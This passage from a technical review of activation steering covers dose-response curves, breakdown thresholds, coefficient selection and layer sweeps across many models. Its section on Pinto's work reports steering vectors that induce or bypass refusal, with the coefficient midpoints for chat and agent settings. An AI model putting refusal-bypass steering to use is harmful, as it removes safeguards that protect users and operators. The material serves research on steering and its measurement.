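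The target concept, by contrast, gains in proportion to $\alpha$ from the start, so weak steering promotes it with little increase in cross-entropy. In the three-word example, $\alpha=0.5$ raises the probability of a joy word from 0.12 to 0.19 and adds 0.018 to the cross-entropy. At $\alpha=1$ the probability is 0.29 and the increase in cross-entropy is 0.086, and at $\alpha=2.5$ they are 0.73 and 0.84. The quadratic formula gives only 0.39 for the last increase, so it is unreliable for strong steering.

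### Very large coefficients

In the simplified model the logits grow without limit. A transformer behaves differently because it normalizes the residual stream before computing the logits. If the code adds $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$, the logits are

$$y(\alpha)=\mathrm{LN}\bigl(h^{(\ell)}+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\bigr)W^\top,$$

where $W$ is the output matrix and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that later layers write. Each later layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so what it writes has a bounded size however large $\alpha$ becomes. Eventually $\alpha v$ dwarfs both other terms. The final normalization then removes its length, and the logits approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)W^\top$.

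The prompt enters the equation only through $h^{(\ell)}$ and $R(\alpha)$, so at this limit it no longer affects the output. If the code steers every token, the model draws each new token from the same fixed distribution, which helps explain why heavily steered text repeats itself. The cross-entropy levels off for the same reason, whereas in the simplified model, which has no normalization, it would keep rising almost linearly.

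### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models were a one-layer GPT with 9 million weights, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In the main experiments, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a middle layer at every prompt token towards one of twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. They then tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most probable at $\alpha=200$. As predicted, most of these probabilities rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The most probable words usually suited the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. The words for lying were a stranger mixture that included "absurd", "truth" and "spiritual".

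The tokens that dominated at high strength were generally those with the highest $M$, as the simplified model predicts, only when the vector was added at the last layer.

The paper measured how often a concept appeared in whole texts by generating 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and having Gemma 3 12B label each one. Most curves of frequency against strength were roughly sigmoid, but the appendix calls the prediction of this shape only "more often true than false". Curves from early layers were erratic, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. In some settings, the most likely next token became a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated without mentioning the concept.

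In Gemma 3 1B, the score for evil rose, dipped and rose again as the coefficient increased. The first rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. When the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that should not count, most of the first rise disappeared. A bump in a dose-response curve can therefore come from the scoring alone.

Cross-entropy results were more uniform. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy was lowest near a coefficient of zero, rose in both directions and levelled off at large coefficients. MMLU scores also fell as the coefficient for evil rose.

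### Why other studies find an inverted U

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, pirate speech and impressions of Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. As the coefficient increased, the trait score rose at first, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout the range and approached zero at the top.

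The two groups gave their judges different criteria. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told theirs to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so a reply that repeats "joyful" a hundred times counts as joyful. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate how much the whole answer showed each trait, using a separate scoring guide for each one. Repeated words would probably score low under such a guide, even though coherence was rated separately.

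In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect on behaviour from the effect on quality. For each prompt they prepared a matched pair of answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review, and computed the probability of each under steering. The log of the ratio of the two probabilities measures preference for the concept. Their sum measures utility, the model's ability to give a valid answer of either kind. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose linearly while the coefficient was near zero, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

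Xu and colleagues assume that preference and utility are independent, so they multiply the two to get the probability that an answer is valid and shows the concept. Suppose that raising the coefficient takes preference from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, while utility falls from 1 to 0.98, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The product goes from 0.20 to 0.49, 0.72, 0.48 and 0.10, which is an inverted U. The same steering in the same model can therefore produce a sigmoid for the concept and an inverted U for whole answers. Someone who wants usable text should look for the coefficient where the inverted U peaks, because the sigmoid keeps rising even as utility falls.

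The peak's position varies with the behaviour. In Bas and Novak's sweep, stylistic features and personas such as pirates reached the highest trait scores at modest coefficients. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier, and public figures did worst. The ranking of categories is less certain than the shape of the curve, because in the same paper's comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 and personas only 67.1.

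They also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, which they attribute to a more stable vector. But they report that the raw difference between the two sets of activations shrank as they added examples. If the vector became shorter, it would need a larger coefficient to have the same relative strength, which may explain some of the shift.

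Some behaviours have no useful peak as the coefficient rises. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns across five traits of a tool-using model. Autonomy and deference followed an inverted U with a sudden drop. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate coefficients, then settled into a quite different style of output at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user, without replacing it with another action.

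The paper argues that coherence depends on a vector's direction as well as its size, because at a coefficient of 3 the model stayed coherent with the autonomy vector but not with the deference vector. However, the deference vector was 2.7 times as long (28.5 versus 10.6), so the same coefficient changed the activations 2.7 times as much, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of direction from that of size.

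### How much a random vector does

A large enough vector changes a model's answers regardless of its direction. Researchers repeat the coefficient sweep with random vectors of the same length to find out how much of an effect comes from the intended direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy, using ten random vectors on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B.

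The test contained 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The score is the log probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. It was 1.01 in unsteered Gemma and 3.00 in unsteered Qwen. The experiment compared a targeted difference-of-means vector, built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. All vectors had length 1. The targeted vector points towards sycophancy, so reducing sycophancy requires a negative coefficient.

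| Model | Vector | Coefficient | Change in score | Average change from random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | targeted | −2,000 | −0.88 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 27B | three roles | +2,000 | −0.52 to −0.71 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3 32B | targeted | −200 | −1.97 | −1.10 |
| Qwen 3 32B | three roles | +200 | −1.70 to −2.27 | −0.76 |

In Gemma, the average curve for the roles had separated from the band for random vectors by the time the coefficient reached 1,000. The gap was widest at 2,000, and the next value tested was 5,000. Random vectors had little effect at these strengths, so most of the effect comes from the direction of the role vectors.

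Qwen's curves were steeper and harder to interpret. The average random vector produced more than half the change that the targeted vector did, and individual random vectors varied so much that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random mean. This may be partly because unsteered Qwen agreed with the user 84% of the time. A model that has stopped processing the question would choose the agreeing answer about half the time, so damage alone can look like a reduction in sycophancy. At a coefficient of 500, the model did break down in some conditions. For example, the vector for a pacifist role made it repeat "the truth that is the truth".

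### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, how small a dose produces a given effect, from its efficacy, the largest effect any dose can produce. When a steering vector has less effect in a new setting, a larger coefficient will restore the effect if potency has fallen, but no coefficient will if efficacy has fallen.

Pinto (2026) applies this to agents in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. Researchers usually choose a coefficient in single-turn chat, but a deployed model may work through several turns with tool descriptions and formatting rules in its prompt. Pinto steered six models to induce or bypass refusal in both settings and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of each coefficient sweep. The curve's midpoint, called the EC50 in pharmacology, is the coefficient that produces half the maximum effect, so a lower midpoint means higher potency. The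 table gives the six comparisons that passed Pinto's checks.

| Model and goal | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
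| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

Most of these models needed less steering as agents than in chat. Only Llama needed more, but this increase is uncertain because its confidence interval included zero when Pinto excluded coefficients beyond the range in which readings were reliable. The smaller Qwen model showed no clear change.

The fitted maximum effects in the two settings agreed to within 0.013, but Pinto does not conclude from this that efficacy was equal. When the goal is to bypass refusal, the curve flattens once refusals reach their floor, so a vector that could have suppressed more of them would give the same plateau.

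Pinto shows that the ratio of a vector's effect in the agent to its effect in chat depends on the coefficient, although it is often calculated at only one. For Llama, the ratio rose from 0.07 at a low coefficient to 1.11 at a high one, while for Qwen2.5-7B, steered to refuse, it fell from 10 to 0.84. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score this way, the ratio crossed 1 within the range of coefficients tested, so the same vector appeared stronger in the agent than in chat at one coefficient and weaker at another.

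A dose-response curve should be fitted only to coefficients below the point where the text breaks down, because the collapse can distort the midpoint. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B to refuse as an agent, the score was 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and about zero at 43, where only 1% of outputs were coherent. The fit included this collapse and put the midpoint at 37, which implied that the agent needed 20 units more than chat. Judging by where the measured scores first crossed the halfway mark, the agent needed 3.6 units less than chat. Pinto excluded the case.

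### What a fitted slope leaves out

Many papers summarise the dose-response curve by its slope. This practice comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), in which Tan, Chanin and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 multiple-choice datasets. At each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer showing the behaviour, then averaged the differences. They fitted a straight line to the seven averages and called its slope the steerability. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same score.

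A slope describes the curve well while the curve is nearly straight. Tan and colleagues chose logits over probabilities partly because logits should respond more linearly, and they kept their multipliers close to zero. The fit varied in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). In Gemma-3-12B, steering moved the sycophancy rate between 63% and 82%, and a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector made from one kind of sycophancy and applied to another moved the rate by only 11 points, and a straight line accounted for about half of the variation.

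Over a wider range of coefficients, the slope can be badly wrong. In the three-word example, the probability of "happy" nearly quadruples between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=2.5$ and then returns to where it began. A straight line fitted to the five values in the table is exactly flat. Bas and Novak report negative slopes for most of their personas. An inverted U gives a negative slope when most of the tested coefficients lie beyond its peak, so these results don't mean that the vectors failed.

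A slope also can't separate potency from efficacy. Suppose one vector has an effect of $0.8\,\alpha/(\alpha+4)$ and another has an effect of $0.4\,\alpha/(\alpha+2)$. Both curves start with a slope of 0.2, but the first vector's maximum effect is twice as large, and it needs twice the coefficient to reach half its maximum. If a curve is straight over the tested range, shifting it sideways doesn't change its slope, so a change in potency can go unnoticed. Tan and colleagues had tried other ranges of multipliers and found similar trends, so Pinto does not conclude from this that they were wrong.

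Even a good fit to the average can fail to show what happens to individual prompts. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, steering pushed almost half of the inputs away from the intended answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) therefore reports the size of the effect on each input and the share of inputs that move the wrong way, alongside the slope.

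## Finding the strength at which output breaks

To choose a coefficient, a researcher needs to know how far it can rise before the text becomes unusable. Sometimes a coefficient that ruins the output is only slightly larger than one that has no effect. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its model keep referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. Louapre steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards the Eiffel Tower, using a sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 15 of 32 as a vector of length 1, and tested coefficients from 0 to 14 on 50 instructions.

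At coefficients below 5, the answers hardly changed. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. The change was sharpest between 7 and 9, about half the typical activation norm at that layer. Above 10, the model mentioned the tower less and produced strings such as "E E E E E".

Even the best coefficient, 8.5, gave mediocre results. On 400 new instructions, a judge model's scores out of 2 averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model told to mention the tower scored higher on all three, with 1.55 for fluency.

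Anthropic reported coefficients of 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature, that would be 24 to 48, but nearly all output at coefficients above 20 was gibberish.

### Signs of failure

The mildest failure is fluent text on the wrong subject. Some models partly recover from it. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) describes Llama-3.3-70B going off topic and then correcting itself within the same answer. The model made more than one attempt in 7.4% of answers, and in 31.7% when prompted to monitor itself. With stronger steering, a model ignores the instruction, repeats phrases, or gets stuck on a dash or a single word. With the strongest steering, it gives the same output for every prompt.

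No single automatic measure catches all of these failures.

| Failure | Automatic sign | What the sign misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to the steered topic, ignored instructions | a judge's score for relevance or instruction-following | little, but each score costs a call to a judge model |
| Repeated phrases, punctuation loops | share of repeated three-token sequences; how far the text compresses | scrambled text without repetition |
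| Scrambled text, sudden changes of language | perplexity under the unsteered model; a language detector | loops, which are easy to predict |
| The same output for every prompt | similarity between answers to unrelated prompts | damage that differs from prompt to prompt |

Perplexity alone can be misleading, because a low value can mean either good text or a repetitive loop. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some models collapsed into repetition such as "contentment contentment", which had low perplexity because a repeated word is easy to predict. Qwen2.5 instead switched to Chinese, and its perplexity exceeded 2,400. Detecting both kinds of failure therefore requires a measure of repetition as well as perplexity.

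Repetition takes little compute to measure and predicts quality well. In Louapre's sweep, the share of repeated three-token sequences had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction-following. Louapre considers values above 0.2 a sign of damage in short answers. The average at the best coefficient was 0.27, so many of the answers at that setting were already breaking down.

Khan and colleagues used a filter that rejects an output if it has fewer than five tokens, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or has a perplexity above about 148 under the unsteered model. This catches "E E E E E" but not a looping phrase such as "the truth that is the truth that is", because no token repeats immediately and the perplexity is low.

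The target score can stay high even as the output breaks down. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that strongly steered models kept writing in the intended language while their text became repetitive. The strength at which output breaks can also depend on the sign of the coefficient. In *Model vs. User* (2026), steering a Qwen model towards valuing power raised its repetition score to as much as 0.46, while steering it the opposite way, towards universalism, caused no such rise. A limit found for positive coefficients therefore needs a separate check before it is applied to negative ones.

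Coherence scores from a judge model cover more kinds of failure, but their meaning depends on the judge's instructions. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) used a scale on which 0 is text that makes no sense, 50 is rambling and 100 is an answer that shows clear understanding of the question. The judge ignored correctness, so a coherent but false answer could score 100. The coherence score in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* covers only fluency, structure and grammar. A fluent answer to the wrong question could score well on this second scale and badly on the first, so a minimum score of 80 would not mean the same thing on both.

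### What counts as broken

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* defines the breaking point as the smallest coefficient at which most outputs are corrupted or incoherent. Other researchers stop at lower coefficients. Some require a minimum average coherence, either a fixed number or a share of the unsteered score, and others limit how much capability the model may lose. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) allowed perplexity on Wikipedia text to rise by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy to fall by at most 3%, both relative to the unsteered model.

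These rules can give very different limits for the same sweep. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Coefficient | Target score | Average coherence | Corrupted outputs | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text | Relative fall in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12 | 94 | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 30 | 91 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 55 | 86 | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| 8 | 74 | 78 | 15% | 28% | 11% |
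| 10 | 70 | 58 | 38% | 70% | 24% |
| 12 | 35 | 30 | 72% | 190% | 45% |

The breaking point is a coefficient of 12, so a researcher who only wants to avoid corrupting most outputs could go up to 10. Requiring a coherence of at least 75 lowers the maximum to 8, and requiring 90% of the unsteered coherence lowers it to 6. The capability budget lowers it to 4, where the target score is 30 instead of 74. A reported "maximum coefficient" is therefore of little use to someone else deciding how strongly to steer unless the paper also gives the rule used to set it.

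Steering settings that keep output coherent can still reduce capability. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* chose the settings with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of baseline coherence, but adding a fixed vector at these settings lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks. The coherence limit was also based on single replies, and coherence declined over ten-turn conversations when a fixed vector steered the model toward compassion.

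None of these rules tests whether the target behaviour also appears on prompts where it shouldn't. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) therefore calls a coefficient safe only if every target prompt yields the intended programming language and no control prompt does. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest safe coefficient was 8 for Rust, 4 for PHP and 0 for C#.

### Sweeping coarsely, then finely

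Since the limit may be anywhere in a wide range, a sweep should begin with coefficients that double at each step. Relative strengths of $c$ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 cover most reported cases. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steers single neurons, output collapsed when the added vector was 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the activation in Qwen and Llama models, but at only 0.31 times in Gemma. Louapre's Llama model broke down at roughly 0.6, so the ratio is only a guide to the range, even within a model family.

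The next step is to test evenly spaced values between the last coefficient that passes and the first that fails. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows why a coarse sweep isn't enough. With steering at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, all 313 outputs had a coherence above 50 at a coefficient of 1. That share fell to 20% at 3 and 1% at 5. The breaking point is therefore between 1 and 3, and testing values such as 1.5, 2 and 2.5 would narrow it down.

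After the sweep, the researcher picks the coefficient with the highest target score within the quality limit. In the invented table, this is 8 whether the limit is a coherence of 75 or only the breaking point, because the target score is already falling at 10.

Louapre combined the judge's scores for the concept, instruction-following and fluency into a harmonic mean instead of setting a fixed limit. The harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and it is zero whenever any score is zero. A simple average would have favoured no steering, since an unsteered model scores nearly 2 for both instruction-following and fluency. On the 400 instructions, the harmonic mean averaged 0.44 per answer. The judge gave only scores of 0, 1 or 2, so the smallest harmonic mean above zero is 1. At least 56% of the answers must therefore have scored 0 on at least one measure, even though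 the average scores on the three measures were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78.

### Binary search for a target coherence

Comparing steering methods at the same coefficient is unfair, because one may do more damage than another. Heyman and Vandeputte instead compare them at equal coherence, for example 80 out of 100. They find the coefficient for each method by binary search:

1. Set $\alpha_{\min}=0$ and $\alpha_{\max}=10$.
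2. Set $\alpha=(\alpha_{\min}+\alpha_{\max})/2$, generate answers with this coefficient, and average their coherence scores.
3. If the average is above the target, set $\alpha_{\min}=\alpha$. Otherwise set $\alpha_{\max}=\alpha$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the two ends are less than 0.01 apart or the search reaches its maximum number of steps.

Each pass halves the interval, so ten passes reduce it from 10 to just under 0.01. Heyman and Vandeputte evaluated each method with ten answers to each of 20 questions, so ten passes would require 2,000 answers. They then estimated the trait score at the target coherence by interpolating between the scores at the nearest coherence values above and below it. If the trait score is 60 at a coherence of 83 and 70 at a coherence of 77, the estimate for a target of 80 is 65.

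The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises. Suppose coherence is 90 at a coefficient of 3, dips to 75 at 5, recovers to 85 at 6 and stays below 80 after 8. The search tests 5 first and, because coherence there is below 80, tries only smaller coefficients and returns a value between 3 and 5. If the dip is at 3 instead, the search may miss it and return a value near 8, which wrongly suggests that all smaller coefficients are safe. A coarse sweep beforehand reveals such dips.

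The upper end of the search range can also be too low. If coherence is still above the target at 10, the search ends at 10 and the result looks like a real limit. Raw coefficients for some models run into the thousands, so the upper end has to be a value that is known to fail. Near the target, one noisy average can send the search permanently into the wrong half of the range. Using the same questions at every step reduces this risk.

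Replacing coherence with another score can also make the search fail. Perplexity may fall again when the output starts to loop. The target score often rises and then falls. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the refusal rate for unsafe requests peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 and was near zero at larger values. A refusal rate below the peak can therefore occur at two different coefficients.

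### How many prompts a stable estimate needs

With 50 prompts per coefficient, Louapre's curve was very noisy. When two settings are tested on $n$ prompts each, the smallest difference in mean score that reaches significance at the 5% level is about $1.96\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. This is 0.39 for 50 prompts and 0.14 for 400. If coherence scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the mean scores at two coefficients must differ by about 10 points to reach significance with 50 prompts, or about 3.5 points with 400.

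Testing many coefficients and keeping the best adds a further risk, because one of them may look good by luck. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, allow for this with a margin of

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates, $N$ the number of test examples and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. For scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of corrupted outputs, all $K$ averages are within $b$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. With ten candidates and $\delta=0.01$, the margin is 0.19 for 100 examples and 0.10 for 400, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 1,500. The formula assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, so it asks for more data than most estimates need.

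Adding prompts helps more than sampling more answers to the same prompt. If half of the variance in coherence comes from differences between prompts, ten answers to each of 20 prompts (200 in total) are only as informative as single answers to 36 different prompts. A sensible plan is to use about 50 prompts for the coarse sweep and 200 to 400 different ones near the limit, with the sampling settings of the final application. Louapre lowered the temperature, which makes sampling less random, and penalized repeated tokens. Together, these changes made the steered text more fluent, so a limit measured with other settings may not hold.

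### Why one coefficient does not suit every prompt

When Louapre asked the steered model "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made it describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When asked for business ideas, the model showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11. A coefficient between 8 and 11 might have worked for both prompts, but that range is narrow.

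*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) states the general condition for a constant coefficient to fail, in a proof about diffusion language models, which generate text by refining it over many steps. Let $\alpha_i^*$ be the smallest coefficient that brings example $i$ to the intended score, and $\bar\alpha$ the largest that keeps every output coherent. If the largest $\alpha_i^*$ exceeds $\bar\alpha$, any constant coefficient either leaves some example short of the intended score or makes some output incoherent. The first outputs to break come from examples that already leaned towards the target and needed the least steering.

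The best strength also depends on the task. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that for Llama-3.2-1B it ranged from 0.03 on one set of reasoning questions to 0.3 on another. Their method recalculates the direction at every step, but they still had to choose the strength separately for each task.

### Setting the coefficient for each input

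Several methods compute the coefficient from the activation itself. MERA, the method of Hedström and colleagues, aims to reduce errors on questions with a fixed set of answers. A linear probe with weights $w$ predicts the model's error from the activation as $w^\top h$. MERA then adds the shortest vector that brings this prediction down to a threshold $\tau$:

$$v=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } w^\top h\le\tau,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\tau-w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w & \text{if } w^\top h>\tau.\end{cases}$$

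The vector lies along $w$ because any other component would add length without changing the prediction. With a threshold of 0.4, an activation with a predicted error of 0.7 moves three times as far as one at 0.5, and one at 0.3 stays where it is. (The paper also gives a compact version of the formula, in which the sign is reversed, so code should follow the version above.)

Hedström and colleagues try ten thresholds on separate calibration data and keep the best one only if its improvement exceeds the margin $b$. Otherwise they don't steer. They tested this method, MERA, on six models of 1 to 3 billion weights. On one yes-or-no task, a Llama model steered with a difference-of-means vector lost 5% of its accuracy without MERA and gained 52% of the possible improvement with it. On the harder MMLU questions, MERA with its own error probe left accuracy unchanged in 19 of 24 comparisons, raised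 it in three and lowered it by 1% in two. The experiments covered only classification and did not test fluency. They also did not compare MERA with a fixed coefficient tuned equally carefully, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from varying the strength between inputs.

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, or DSAS, had a fairer test. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a classifier at each steered layer to tell toxic text from ordinary text, using only 32 sentences of each. For each token, its output $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the token receives

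$$h+g(h)\,\alpha v,$$

so the effective coefficient is close to $\alpha$ on toxic text and close to zero elsewhere. They swept the overall strength both with and without the classifier, and reported the lowest toxicity within the capability budget described above.

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Fixed coefficient | DSAS | MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 13.2% |
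| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

DSAS does better because it barely changes ordinary text, so it can steer toxic text more strongly within the budget. But the budget doesn't measure the quality of the steered answers. In another experiment, the vector steered a model away from bananas. With a fixed coefficient, a story about an old man in a forest turned into a programming exercise. With DSAS and twice the strength, the story continued normally because the classifier protected that unrelated prompt, but a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, where the steering still applied, produced a jumble of files and numbers.

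Heyman and Vandeputte addressed this by comparing methods at equal coherence. They trained a function to set each token's coefficient so that steering imitates how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average trait score at a coherence of 80 was 98.8, against 89.0 for a constant coefficient trained towards the same goal. At the level of coherence that prompting achieved, the function scored 74.7, the constant coefficient 50.1 and prompting itself 95.7, so the function's advantage over the constant coefficient was larger at the stricter limit.

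A smaller comparison had a similar result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models to admit that they didn't know an answer, using a probe to decide on which questions to steer them. With equal drawbacks, admissions on uncertain wrong answers rose by 29, 25 and 17 percentage points with the probe, and by 25, 12 and 15 without it.

Louapre also tried clamping, a simpler way to vary the coefficient. Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value at every token, so it adds less where the feature is already active. In Louapre's test, it increased mentions of the tower without reducing fluency, although AxBench had found clamping less effective than addition in Gemma models.

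All of these methods depend on how well the activation shows where steering is needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* steers only tokens that fall on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary. This worked well over a wider range of layers and coefficients than a fixed vector did, and produced less repetitive text. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, however, many neutral tokens from ordinary questions also fell near or below the boundary. One version of the method moved all tokens below the boundary to the same target value, which reduced the model's capability. Another version moved tokens near the boundary only slightly and preserved capability better.

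## Which layers work best in measured sweeps

In most published layer sweeps, where researchers steer at one layer at a time and compare the results, steering works best somewhere in the middle of the model. The best layer is usually between a quarter and half of the way through the model, though in some models it is closer to two thirds. Two studies of the same model can disagree by about a quarter of the model's depth.

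### How a layer sweep works

The simplest sweep adds the vector at each layer in turn with the same coefficient and keeps the layer with the largest effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a more careful version on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and the seven behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues' work. It has five steps:

1. Compute a difference-of-means vector at every layer from one part of the data.
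2. On a second part, steer at every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, and find the layer where these two settings differ most in the probability of the answer showing the behaviour.
3. Test that layer and the four on either side of it with eight coefficients between −2 and 2.
4. Keep the layer with the highest combined effect in both directions.
5. Choose the coefficient, fix all settings, and measure the effect on a third part of the data.

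If $B_\ell(\alpha)$ is the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour when steering at layer $\ell$, the score in step 4 is

$$G_\ell=\max_{\alpha>0}\bigl[B_\ell(\alpha)-B(0)\bigr]+\max_{\alpha<0}\bigl[B(0)-B_\ell(\alpha)\bigr].$$

In a 32-layer model, this requires testing 118 settings per behaviour, compared with 256 for all eight coefficients at every layer. The average effect across 109 of the chosen settings was almost the same on new data, at 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on the final test.

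### Where the best layers are

Early results from Turner and colleagues and from Panickssery and colleagues pointed to the first half of the model. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) repeated Panickssery and colleagues' set-up on Llama 2 7B Chat. The steering effect rose up to about layer 13 and then declined, which matches the layer used in the original study.

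Two sweeps from 2026 cover newer models and other behaviours. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steered seven models on 20 behavioural styles, such as being organised, taking financial risks or giving in to pressure. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) steered a Qwen model to write like a human user instead of an assistant. The table lists the results in order of relative depth. Some papers divide the layer number by the number of layers minus one, so the depths they report are slightly higher than those in the table.

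| Model | Layers | Behaviours | Strengths tried | Best layers | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 48 | four topics and attitudes | raw coefficients, usually 3 to 20 | 6 to 24 | 0.13–0.50 | Turner and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20 styles | one raw grid for the model | 8 | 0.25 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 20 styles | same | 22 | 0.28 | Liu and colleagues |
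| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | seven behaviours | ±1, then up to ±2 near the best layer | 11 to 13 | 0.34–0.41 | Raj |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32 | writing like a user | 0.1 to 0.3 of each token's norm | 11 to 13 | 0.34–0.41 | Jeong and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | seven behaviours | ±1 | usually 14 or 15 | 0.35–0.38 | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | seven behaviours | ±1, then up to ±2 | 12 to 16 | 0.38–0.50 | Raj |
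| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 styles | one raw grid for the model | 11 | 0.39 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | seven behaviours | ±1 | 13 | 0.41 | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | seven behaviours | ±1, then up to ±2 | 13 to 15 | 0.41–0.47 | Raj |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20 styles | one raw grid for the model | 11 | 0.42 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 20 styles | same | 21 | 0.44 | Liu and colleagues |
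| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 20 styles | same | 20 | 0.48 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 20 styles | same | 32 | 0.50 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | seven behaviours | ±1, then up to ±2 | 17 to 19 | 0.61–0.68 | Raj |

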